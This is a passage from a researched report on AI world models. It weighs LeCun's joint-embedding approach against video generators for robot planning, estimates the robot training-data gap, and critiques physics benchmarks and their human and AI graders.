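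LeCun also has a commercial interest in being right. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris start-up that builds on his alternative. It raised $1.03 billion in its first round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. The company had no product in June 2026, so the evidence for his view comes from research papers, many of them by LeCun and his current or former colleagues.

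### The argument

The first premise is that most detail in a scene is unpredictable. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) makes this claim about data from cameras and sensors in general. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can predict the path of a moving object but not the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

A loss measured on pixels weights each part of a frame by its area. A ball 20 pixels wide covers about 0.03% of a 1280 by 720 frame, while the trees behind it may cover half, so much of the network's capacity goes into predicting foliage.

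A robot about to pick up a cup needs to predict where the cup and its gripper will be after each action it might take, but not what the leaves will do. It may have to compare thousands of possible actions, and a model that predicts full pictures uses computation on the leaves for every one. LeCun therefore wants the model to turn the scene into an abstract representation, a set of numbers that omits unpredictable detail, and to predict only those numbers.

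The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is a matter of degree, because a large enough network might learn both the foliage and the ball. The third depends on the task. The weave of a cloth doesn't matter to a robot pushing a box, but it may matter to one mending a shirt. Developers train a general model before anyone has chosen the task.

### How joint-embedding prediction works

LeCun proposed his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. "Embedding" means representation. Like the video generators described earlier, a JEPA has an encoder that turns a clip into numbers. But it has no decoder, so the numbers don't need to contain enough detail to rebuild the clip.

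To train V-JEPA 2, Meta's researchers cut each clip $y$ into blocks two frames long and 16 pixels on each side, then removed some of the blocks to make an incomplete clip $x$. One encoder, $E_\theta$, processes the incomplete clip. A predictor, $P_\phi$, takes the result, along with markers $\Delta_y$ that give the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the representations of those blocks. A second encoder, $E_{\bar\theta}$, processes the complete clip and supplies the correct answers. Training reduces the difference between the two:

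$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences over the missing blocks only. If a missing block shows part of a tree, the predictor has to match only what the second encoder recorded about it, which might be little more than "leaves".

The model can minimize this loss without learning anything if both encoders give the same numbers for every clip, because the predictor is then always right. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, calls this representation collapse.

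V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by updating its two encoders differently. The "sg" in the formula stands for "stop gradient", which means that training never adjusts the second encoder to reduce the error. Instead, the second encoder's weights are a moving average of the first's, so they change slowly. This setup makes it harder for the two encoders to drift towards the same trivial answer, even though that answer would still give zero error.

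Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, consider such methods fragile and use a more direct one. They add a second term to the loss that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Identical representations have no spread, so this term penalizes them heavily. The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours.

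### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Assran and colleagues trained the encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. Watching alone doesn't teach the effects of a robot's commands, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) also points out. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings from the DROID collection. The new model predicts the next representation from the current one and an action.

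To use the model, a person gives it a photograph of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. The planning program tries 800 random actions in the model and measures how far each predicted representation is from that of the goal photograph. It then draws a new batch of actions close to the best ones, for ten rounds in all. The arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again.

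The researchers tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded robot movements. In one laboratory they also compared it with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, which they had trained further on DROID to respond to actions. The comparison with Cosmos is a rare direct test of the two kinds of world model on the same control tasks.

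| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2 also took only 16 seconds to choose an action, against four minutes for Cosmos. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, calls this a fifteenfold advantage, but that understates the difference because Cosmos tried fewer actions, only 80 per round. Cosmos took about 0.3 seconds per action tried and V-JEPA 2 took about 0.002, which makes V-JEPA 2 about 150 times faster.

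These results support the claim that predicting pictures makes planning slow. They are weaker evidence that it leaves a model with a poorer representation of the scene. Cosmos has 7 billion parameters, far more than V-JEPA 2's predictor, and it has to remove noise in repeated steps, so some of the speed difference comes from size and sampling method. It also had a tenth as many tries in each round of planning, and giving it the same number would have taken about 40 minutes per action. V-JEPA 2's developers ran the comparison and, as far as they knew, nobody had tried to control a robot with Cosmos before. Video generators have since become much faster, so repeating the test with a current one might give quite different results.

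The researchers also helped V-JEPA 2 with the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Planning further ahead was difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

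### The successors of 2026

*RoboJEPA*, from Meta and academic partners, removes the intermediate photographs. Its largest predictor has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15,000 hours of video covering 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final state, it grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. The pick-and-place rate is much lower than V-JEPA 2's, but the task is harder because the model has to find the intermediate steps itself.

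The researchers also tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, meaning a model that could already handle images and text and was then trained to output robot actions. It scored 53% on pick-and-place, 5% on grasping and 0% on lifting. It took instructions in words, and the researchers suspect that "lift" was rare in its training data, so they don't treat the scores as directly comparable.

*RoboJEPA* partly connects a falling loss to new abilities, which the scaling curves for video generators fail to do. In a simulated kitchen, models began to move the arm to a target after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training. Steering around an obstacle took about $10^{21}$, and no model could push an object towards a target until about $10^{22}$. At first, smaller models often beat larger ones at the obstacle task. The trend became clear only after the researchers changed the last phase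 of training to train the model to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. The researchers also think their models have learned nearly all they can from the data. JEPAs can learn to see from internet video, but the shortage of robot recordings still limits them.

AMI Labs' own line of work tackles long tasks by predicting at several time scales. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%, but adding a fourth lowered it to 63%.

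This work also tests the idea that a JEPA discards what doesn't matter. *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes the approach as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant, but something can be predictable without being relevant. One of Zhang and colleagues' test worlds contains a distracting dot that moves smoothly and occasionally jumps to a random place. The dot is irrelevant to the task, but the lowest level still encoded its position, which is usually predictable one step ahead. Higher levels, whose predictions span more of the jumps, gradually lost it. In the maze, they likewise lost the pose of the robot's legs but kept the robot's position. In the datasets where a robot handles objects, fast and slow movements were less distinct, and the higher levels discarded little.

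Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the benefit of abstraction from the benefit of splitting a long task into parts. They compared their model with one that had the same time scales but used a single representation throughout. The comparison model did about as well in two of the four environments and somewhat worse in a third. In the maze, it solved only a little more than half as many tasks. So abstraction can help a great deal, but these experiments show a large effect in only one simulated environment. Reliability outside the training conditions is another open problem. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, warns that planning can fail when conditions change and the model stays frozen.

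### Replies from the generative side

A diffusion model samples one plausible arrangement of the leaves, so it doesn't have to predict where each leaf will be. LeCun's warning applies best to models that output a single best guess, which averages the possible arrangements into a blur. If "fail" means that generators can't make coherent video, he was wrong, because they already do. His point about wasted effort still holds, because a generator has to compute leaves that no robot needs.

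V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA each make a single best guess, so averaging can affect them too. The encoder can safely ignore the leaves outside the window, but a robot trying to catch a pencil balanced on its point needs to know that it may fall left or right. One prediction can't express both possibilities and may land somewhere between them. *VJEPA* (2026), which is not a Meta model despite its name, proposes predicting a probability distribution over representations instead. According to *From Generation to Simulation*, only theory and toy experiments support this proposal so far.

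Another reply is that most video generators predict a compressed code, not pixels. Cosmos does too, so the robot experiment compared two kinds of representation. An abstract representation can also be large. V-JEPA 2's robot model turns a frame with about 197,000 colour values into some 360,000 numbers. The two kinds of representation differ in how they are trained. A generator's code must be good enough to rebuild the picture, whereas a JEPA's representation must be predictable from its surroundings. LeCun's case depends on this making a large practical difference, which can't be judged from the size of the code.

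People can also check a generated video. Anyone can see if the gripper passes through the cup, but nobody can read a prediction made of 360,000 numbers. RoboJEPA uses a separately trained diffusion decoder to turn its predictions into pictures, and the larger models' pictures showed objects and points of contact more accurately. However, the decoder invents three of every four frames and fills in motion that the features don't contain, so it may be partly responsible for a convincing picture.

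Some researchers are combining the methods. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes systems that feed JEPA features into vision-language-action models. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a JEPA together with a policy that proposes actions, so the planner doesn't have to start its search from random actions.

### What this view predicts

LeCun's view and the scaling view both allow for rapid progress, and *RoboJEPA* itself supports scaling. They differ on whether progress in video generation is a sign of progress in agents. If LeCun is right, generators could keep producing longer and better-looking clips while doing little to help robots plan, and the best agents would come from models that can't generate video. World Labs, a company that builds generative world models, expects the opposite. Its *Atlas* (2026) presents one model for text, images, video and 3D, lists helping robots plan among the uses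 of world models, and forecasts that more training compute will keep improving the model.

A fair test would give a JEPA and a video generator the same robot data, similar numbers of parameters and the same time to choose each action. LeCun's argument implies that the JEPA should win, and by more when the scene contains a lot of irrelevant movement, which an experimenter could add by playing random programmes on a television behind the robot's table. The scaling view implies that the generator's disadvantage should shrink as the generator gets larger. If the generator succeeded more often than the JEPA at picking up and placing objects to match a single goal picture, even with the television on, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's argument.

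## The view that progress will be slow and uneven

Many roboticists accept that learning from data works but expect slow progress on tasks that require a machine to touch things. They disagree with technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who, according to The Robot Report, expect humanoid robots to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

Rodney Brooks, Ken Goldberg and Sergey Levine give different reasons why robots are hard to train. Brooks stresses the sense of touch, Goldberg the shortage of robot data, and Levine the weakness of substitutes for that data. Levine is much more hopeful than the other two about how soon robots will be useful. All three have founded robotics companies, so each has a commercial interest in the approach he recommends.

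### Touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks criticizes Figure and Tesla for planning to train humanoid robots on video of people at work. He thinks the plan will fail because dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. Brooks ran a robotics group at MIT for many years, and his companies' products include the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

He points to an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Each fingertip has about 1,000 pressure receptors, and some nerve endings detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. A camera would have to detect the same slip from a tiny movement that the fingers often hide.

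Brooks also argues against assuming that the methods that worked for speech, images and language will work for touch. He argues that engineers prepared each of those earlier kinds of data in a way that suited it. Speech systems typically cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques that telephone engineers had developed. Image networks receive pixels in a grid and detect the same patterns anywhere in it. Language models receive text cut into tokens. People had long known how to record and transmit sound, pictures and writing, but they have no comparable way to store a touch and play it back.

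The match experiment doesn't fully support Brooks's conclusion. The woman did light the match, and she had suddenly lost a sense she had always relied on, whereas a robot could learn from the start to manage without it. When a reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful, Brooks replied that speed wasn't his point and that current approaches won't learn the tasks at all. Reaching into the pocket of a bag and finding the right object by feel, which he mentions in another reply, is a better example for that claim because a camera outside the bag can't help.

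Touch sensors are the obvious remedy, and Brooks favours them. He describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT that holds a robot hand about 10 centimetres from the wearer's hand. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels the forces at their joints, while sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record contact. Brooks considers this a step forward but far from human touch. He also knows of no jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, which is another obstacle.

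The data may also reflect people's sense of touch indirectly. Someone who handles objects with wearable recording pincers can feel resistance and adjust to it, and the recording captures the adjustment. A policy can learn to copy that adjustment if the camera shows what prompted it, but the camera can't show this inside the bag.

### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he questions how soon. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares the data used to train large vision-language models with the data available for robots. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train the vision-language models.

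He cites the conversion from data to time without spelling it out, but it is easy to get a similar figure. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each worth three quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the reading time in years is

$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times0.75}{240\times525{,}600}\approx 89{,}000$$

Someone who read for eight hours a day would need three times as long, so the figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

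Training a robot requires video paired with the robot's movements. Operators usually produce this data by remotely guiding a robot through the same task repeatedly. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, which a group of people and robots had collected in less than a year. If collection continued at one year of data per year, matching the amount of data used to train language models would take 100,000 years.

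That answer depends heavily on the assumption that collection never speeds up. If $D$ is the amount of data still needed, $r$ is the starting rate of collection per year, and the rate doubles every year, the time $T$ is

$$T=\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{D\ln 2}{r}\right)$$

With Goldberg's own figures, this gives about 16 years.

The starting rate of data collection has also changed. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025 by Generalist, a start-up that trains AI models for robots, claims 270,000 hours of recordings, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. That is about 31 years of recordings, with about 59 more years' worth added every year.

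| Data needed | Starting rate of collection | Time if the rate stays constant | Time if the rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years | 1 year of data per year | 100,000 years | 16 years |
| 100,000 years | 59 years of data per year | 1,700 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 years | 59 years of data per year | 16 years | 3.6 years |

It isn't clear which column is more realistic. Generalist's total passed half a million hours by April 2026, which fits a steady rate about as well as yearly doubling. Investors are paying for more data. The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* reports that Generalist raised $400 million and another start-up, Human Archive, is putting head-mounted cameras on gig workers. If recording cost $10 an hour in wages, 100,000 years of it would cost about $9 billion. Though large, that sum makes the gap look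 much less permanent than Goldberg's headline figure does.

The bigger uncertainty is what should count as robot data. Generalist's hours of data come largely from people wearing pincers that record small movements and what the wearer sees. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls these pincers "data hands". Goldberg's definition requires a robot's own motion commands, so most of those hours wouldn't count.

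The variety of training data matters as well. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. This is far more than the one-year dataset in his calculation, but a robot can't learn to cook from data about sorting parcels. Generalist also found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the amount.

However, robots may need much less data than language models did. Meta's V-JEPA 2, pretrained on internet video, needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and Runway designed Praxis-1 to reduce the need for robot data in the same way. The last row of the table assumes that robots need only 1% as much data as language models, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Goldberg's calculation is good evidence that robot data was scarce in 2025, but we can't use it to predict when the scarcity will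 end.

### Substitutes for robot experience

Simulation could in principle fill the gap for very little money, but Goldberg says it works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips and not for robots that handle objects. Grasping depends on friction, slight changes in an object's shape, and exactly where its surface meets the gripper. These are hard to measure and model, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

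Online video shows real objects and real friction, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of it. But two-dimensional video doesn't record each finger's precise movement in three dimensions, and Goldberg doesn't expect computer vision to recover that movement reliably in the foreseeable future.

Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has a more general objection to relying on simulation. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that a system can rehearse and compare possible actions using experience it generates itself, but can't learn anything new about the world that way. New information has to come from someone who writes the simulator's equations or from recordings of the world.

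Patel asked why pilots can learn in simulators. Levine answered that pilots know they will have to fly a real aircraft. A model trained on both simulated and real data has no information about which of the two matters, and is optimized for both. Commenters on Levine's essay about substitute data discuss a related difficulty. More capable models are better at distinguishing substitute data from real data, so what they learn from one may carry over less to the other. Developers can hide the differences, perhaps by masking the human hands in a video, but this also removes information that the model could have used.

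Levine still sees a use for substitutes. In May 2026 he told Heater (2026), in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, that they help more when added to a model that has already learned from a lot of real-world data. He also thinks real-world data is easier to collect than many researchers assume. One of his company's robots has assembled boxes for a chocolate factory across the street, and another makes coffee in the office. These experiments are small, but he hopes many robots will eventually learn from their work. The most useful jobs to learn from are ones that a robot does fairly well but sometimes gets wrong.

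Generalist's later results put some pressure on Levine's argument. The company claims that it pretrained GEN-1, released in April 2026, without any robot data, using recordings from people with wearable devices. It then needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist reports these success rates:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
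| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's headline comparison, an average of 99% against 64% for the older model, matches the averages of these three tasks. The comparison between GEN-0 and the version without pretraining is the most informative because it isolates the effect of pretraining. GEN-1 also had more computing power, reinforcement learning and other improvements, so we can't tell how much of its advantage came from more data. The company ran all the tests itself and acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%.

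If the results hold up, recordings of people can replace most of the robot data for at least some tasks. The results don't show that simulation can do the same. People wearing the pincers handle real objects, so weight and friction are correct in every recording, and only the robot's body is missing. That fits Levine's claim that information must come from the world, but it is evidence against the view that most of it must come from robots.

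Generalist also reports a scaling law for GEN-0. The error in predicting the next action on a task falls with the amount of pretraining data $D$:

$$L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $D_c$ and $\alpha_D$ are fitted constants. More pretraining reduced the error on all 16 sets of tasks the company tested. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Success rates on real robots also rose with more pretraining, but at that stage the highest rates, up to 99%, still required more than 550 hours of data from those tasks.

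In August 2026, Generalist went further and claimed that GEN-1.5 could learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When the researchers swapped the brush for a banana, it swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Li notes that a few seconds can't teach a robot to grasp or control objects from scratch. The demonstration shows the model which task to do, and the model must already have nearly all the necessary skill. If pretraining never covered finding objects by touch, 12 seconds is unlikely to be enough.

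Even a 99% success rate limits where a robot can work. GEN-1 takes about 12 seconds to fold a box, so at full speed it would attempt about 300 an hour and fail on about three. Goldberg says Ambi's sorting machines drop a parcel a few times an hour and people help when they do. A few failures an hour are acceptable in a warehouse with staff nearby, but much less so in the home of someone who can't pick things up.

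Levine thinks judgment is becoming a bigger obstacle than basic movement. He describes a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away without washing it again. More practice at gripping wouldn't fix this, but progress in language models might.

### Agents that stay in simulation

Very little of this applies to an agent that acts only in a virtual world. That world may have no touch, or only the contact forces its programmers included. Data is also easy to generate. If 10,000 copies of a simulator each run 100 times faster than real time, they produce 100,000 years of experience in about five weeks.

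Levine's point about information also applies differently to agents in video games. A chess program can improve by playing against itself because the rules contain all the information about the game, and practice turns those rules into skill. For an agent in a video game, the game is the world, so playing it gives the agent real experience of that world. The limits on progress are how many different worlds and tasks people can supply, how reliably a program can check success, and how much computing power is available.

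Progress with real robot hands can therefore be slow even while progress in games is fast, so rising scores in games are weak evidence about real hands. Simulated robots are an intermediate case. A robot that learns to walk in simulation has a fair chance of walking in reality, but one that learns to thread a needle may have learned to exploit errors in the simulator's model of friction.

### Expectations for the end of 2029

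Brooks expects no profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity until late 2035 at the earliest. Part of the problem is safety, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot. He predicts that the successful robots called "humanoids" will have wheels, and that many will have simple grippers instead of human-like hands.

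Goldberg advises putting specialized robots to work over the next few years by combining learned models with conventional engineering, then using the data they collect to extend their skills. Levine is more optimistic. In September 2025, his median estimate for when a robot could run a household on its own was 2030, and he hoped to see robots doing useful work for real customers within a year or two.

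If the slow view is right, robots at the end of 2029 will be good at sorting, packing and folding, tasks where a camera can see the grip and a nearby person can deal with mistakes. They will still be poor at jobs that depend on feel. Scores in simulation will have risen much faster than success with real objects. Brooks cites a list of suitable tests that his colleague Benjie Holson wrote. In one, a robot must hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and fasten at least one button, and in another it must clean peanut butter off its own hand.

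A robot that did such chores reliably in unfamiliar homes by 2029 would show that the slow view was too pessimistic. Brooks would be wrong about what dexterity requires if the robot had learned from ordinary video and had no sense of touch, but if it relied on new touch sensors, he would be wrong only about how long they would take to arrive.

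## Does better-looking video mean a better grasp of physics and cause?

Advocates of scaling expect a video generator's grasp of physics to improve along with its picture quality, while LeCun and other critics expect picture quality to improve faster. A realistic clip of a falling ball can't settle this, because the generator may have learned something general about falling or may have reproduced one of thousands of similar training clips with small changes. Distinguishing the two requires a scene unlike those in the training data, and outsiders rarely know what a commercial generator was trained on.

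### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own models. They wrote a simple two-dimensional simulator in which plain shapes moved at constant speed, collided without losing energy, or flew along a parabola. They gave a diffusion model the first three frames and had it generate the rest. A program then measured the balls' speed in the generated video and compared it with their speed in the simulator.

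Increasing model size and training data worked very well when the test speeds came from the same range as the training speeds. For constant motion, the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* reports a velocity error of 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos and 0.012 for a larger one trained on 3 million. The measuring program gets an error of 0.010 even on the simulator's own videos, so there was little room left for improvement.

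Neither more data nor a larger model solved the problem outside the training range. The team tried an even larger model on constant motion and saw no improvement. They did not test it on the other two tasks because they had limited computing power.

Kang and colleagues conclude from the models' errors that the models copy the closest training example, and that colour matters most to closeness, followed by size, speed and shape. One model had trained only on fast balls, with speeds from 2.5 to 4. Given three frames of a slower ball, it tended to speed the ball up into its training range. After the team added mirror-image videos to the training set, some slow balls reversed direction. In another test, a model that had trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square.

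Other results from the same study are kinder to scaling. The models coped well with unseen collisions if the training examples surrounded them on all sides, even when the gap was large. They also learned to combine familiar objects in new ways. For this test, the team used scenes with four kinds of object drawn from a set of eight, which gives 70 possible combinations, and kept ten of them out of training. Human raters judged the videos of these ten:

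| Model | Combinations in training | Abnormal videos of new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 6 | 67% |
| Largest | 30 | 18% |
| Largest | 60 | 10% |
| Smaller | 60 | 24% |

So both variety and size helped, but it's unclear whether training footage can be varied enough to cover the real world. Choosing four kinds of object from a hundred gives about 3.9 million combinations. If a model must see nearly half of them, as in the second row, there will never be enough footage. The internet may well have enough if the necessary share falls as the number of kinds grows, but we can't tell whether it does from an experiment with eight kinds of object.

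The paper's conclusion that scaling alone is insufficient is safer than the project page's claim that "Video generation fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling." The latter goes further than the experiment supports, since it trained only fairly small models from scratch on moving shapes. Web video shows balls moving at nearly every ordinary speed, so a generator trained on it will encounter gaps like the one in the experiment less often, but the experiment shows what may happen when it does.

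Later work mostly agrees on this pattern. The survey *World Models* concludes that generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws, and it leaves open whether watching video is enough. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found something close to Kang's result in modern generators. Extra training on large numbers of artificial puzzles improved performance on realistic tasks, but only as far as the puzzles covered the skills those tasks needed.

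### What the newer tests ask for

Newer tests evaluate finished generators on a wide range of scenes, but without control over the training data. Their requirements differ too much for their scores to go on a single scale.

Physics-IQ tests video generators on 66 scenarios. The generator continues each scene, and a program compares its video with a recording of the real continuation. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) is a revised version of the test.

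Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026), by contrast, used human raters in *PhyGround*. They gave eight generators 250 prompts, each with a starting picture, and the raters scored each video from 1 to 5 on the physical laws that applied to it. The full list has 13 laws, including gravity, the continuity of liquids and the consistency of shadows.

*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether video generators can show what happens next. Its 436 cases fall into 22 subcategories, and many require everyday knowledge more than mechanics. In one case, a chameleon crawls onto green leaves, and in another, a calendar has to move on by one day. One AI model watches each video and answers five to seven questions about it, and another compares those answers with the correct ones. The final score gives extra weight to questions about the order of events and their causes, so that a video doesn't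 score well just by containing the right objects.

VGI-Bench sets 27 kinds of task, such as finding a way through a maze or untying a knot. An AI judge decides how far the video got towards the goal and counts the rules it broke. The score is the mark for progress multiplied by the average mark for the rules. If a video reaches the goal but breaks one of four rules once, that rule earns half a mark, and the video scores $1 \times (1+1+1+0.5)/4 = 0.875$. A video in which nothing happens breaks no rules but makes no progress, so it scores badly.

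| Test | Who or what grades | Best score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyGround | Human raters | 3.28 (Wan 2.2 and Veo 3.1) | 5 |
| WorldReasonBench | AI models | 39.8 (Seedance 2.0) | 100 |
| VGI-Bench | AI model | 51.0 (Seedance 2.0) | 100 |

ByteDance has since released Seedance 2.5, so the model with the best scores is no longer its newest. On Physics-IQ Verified, *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports a score of 43.6 out of 100 for its own best fine-tuned model starting from a single image, and 45.1 for one that starts from a short video.

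These scores are a weaker measure of absolute ability than they seem. He and colleagues tried each proposed task on several leading generators and kept it only if at least one succeeded and at least one failed. This is a sensible way to separate models, but it also guarantees middling scores, so Seedance's 51 doesn't mean it can do half of all visual tasks. On PhyGround, Lin and colleagues convert 3.3 out of 5 to 66%, but the scale starts at 1, so 3.28 is only 57% of the way from the bottom to the top.

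Better-looking generators broadly do better on these tests. On WorldReasonBench, the five commercial generators scored between 32 and 40 for reasoning, and the six open ones between 14 and 18. The commercial ones led by a similar factor on a separate quality score that combines reasoning, consistency and looks. But among the leaders, a higher quality score does not always come with a higher reasoning score. On scenes about people, Kling had the highest quality score, 87.2 against 76.7 for Sora 2, yet Sora 2 beat it on the reasoning questions by 44.7 to 32.5.

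The weaker generators also fall behind mostly on questions about how things happened and in what order, rather than on what is visible in a still frame. PhyGround's raters gave the lowest marks to the motion and collision of solid objects, which averaged 2.79 across all eight models. Light, shadow and reflection averaged 3.24. Shadows are part of how a picture looks, so it makes sense that a model trained on pictures would learn them sooner.

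### Problems with the graders

Comparing pixels doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But, as Lin and colleagues object, it assumes that only one continuation is right, so a video in which a ball bounces left instead of right scores lower even if both were possible.

Scoring frames by their resemblance to a reference video can also favor generators that get the motion wrong. *RigidBench* (2026) scored eight generators on this resemblance and on how closely objects followed the correct path through space. The two rankings were almost opposite. Wan 2.2's frames resembled the reference most, while the two versions of Seedance 2.0 had the least similar frames and the most accurate paths. When most of a frame is static, a generator can match it well and still put a moving object in the wrong place.

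Even the same generator can get very different scores on the same test. *Physics-IQ Verified* reports 42.8 for Sora 2 on the original test in a run from October 2025, but only 24.7 in December and 25.3 in the main runs of 2026. The October run used different prompt settings, so we can't tell whether the prompts or a change in OpenAI's service caused the drop. The drop of more than 17 points is larger than most of the differences between rival models that people cite from these tests.

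AI judges are cheap and do well on easy comparisons. When Wu and colleagues' human raters saw a large difference between two videos, the AI judge picked the same winner 89% of the time. When the difference was small, it agreed 47.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The judge used eight frames from each video, regardless of length. Sora 2's clips were long, so those frames showed more events, and the judge ranked Sora 2 first. Human raters ranked Sora 2's two entries, which differed in clip length, fifth and sixth, and ranked Seedance 2.0 first.

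Wu and colleagues defend their question-based score by citing its 0.955 correlation with the human ranking, which is less impressive than it sounds. Six commercial entries took the top six places and five open models took the rest. A score that only separated these two groups, and ordered the models within each at random, would reach a correlation of 0.75 on average. Visual appeal also made up 30% of the raters' marks, so the human ranking favours good-looking video.

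The judges are biased in different directions. On PhyGround's videos, Claude Opus 4.7 gave marks about 15% too high compared with people, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave marks about 6% too low. People gave 4.4 to a clip of a teapot turning in front of a mirror, but Gemini misread the reflection and the shadow and gave it 2.2. Lin and colleagues trained a judge on the human marks, and its average error on videos from a generator it hadn't trained on was 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini. But they calculated these errors from average marks for each law, and a judge that gave every video the same average mark would also do well. These errors therefore don't show how far to trust the judge on a single clip.

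Human raters are the best standard available, though they disagree too. When two of PhyGround's raters compared the same pair of videos and neither called it a tie, they picked the same winner 73% of the time. Individual errors largely cancel out across the 352 raters left after quality checks, and randomly chosen halves of the group ranked the models in nearly the same order.

### Prompts that contain the answer

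*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a generated apple may fall because the model has captured the scene's dynamics or because the prompt described the fall. Many tests can't distinguish these two explanations.

PhyGround deliberately includes the physical outcome in its prompts. It expands prompts like "A ball rolls across a table" to say that the ball reaches the edge and falls off, because a ball might also stop before the edge, and raters need to know what they are looking for. As a result, the generator only has to show the ball falling convincingly, without having to predict that it will fall.

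WorldReasonBench tested prompts with and without hints. Sora 2 answered 35.1% of the questions correctly without hints and 45.4% with them. The open models gained 10 to 15 points, a relative improvement of 56% to 85%. So the models have trouble working out what should happen, but they also have trouble showing it, because Sora 2 got more than half of the questions wrong even with hints.

This may explain why the two tests gave different results. On PhyGround, where the prompts state the outcome, the open model Wan 2.2 tied with Google's Veo 3.1. On WorldReasonBench, a faster version of Veo 3.1 scored 35.3, about twice Wan 2.2's 17.5. The tests cover different material, so the prompts may not be the only reason. Still, we would expect these results if Wan 2.2 can depict physical events about as well as Veo 3.1 but is much worse at predicting which event comes next. Automatic prompt rewriting,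 as in the Veo 3 study, may also supply some of the predictions.

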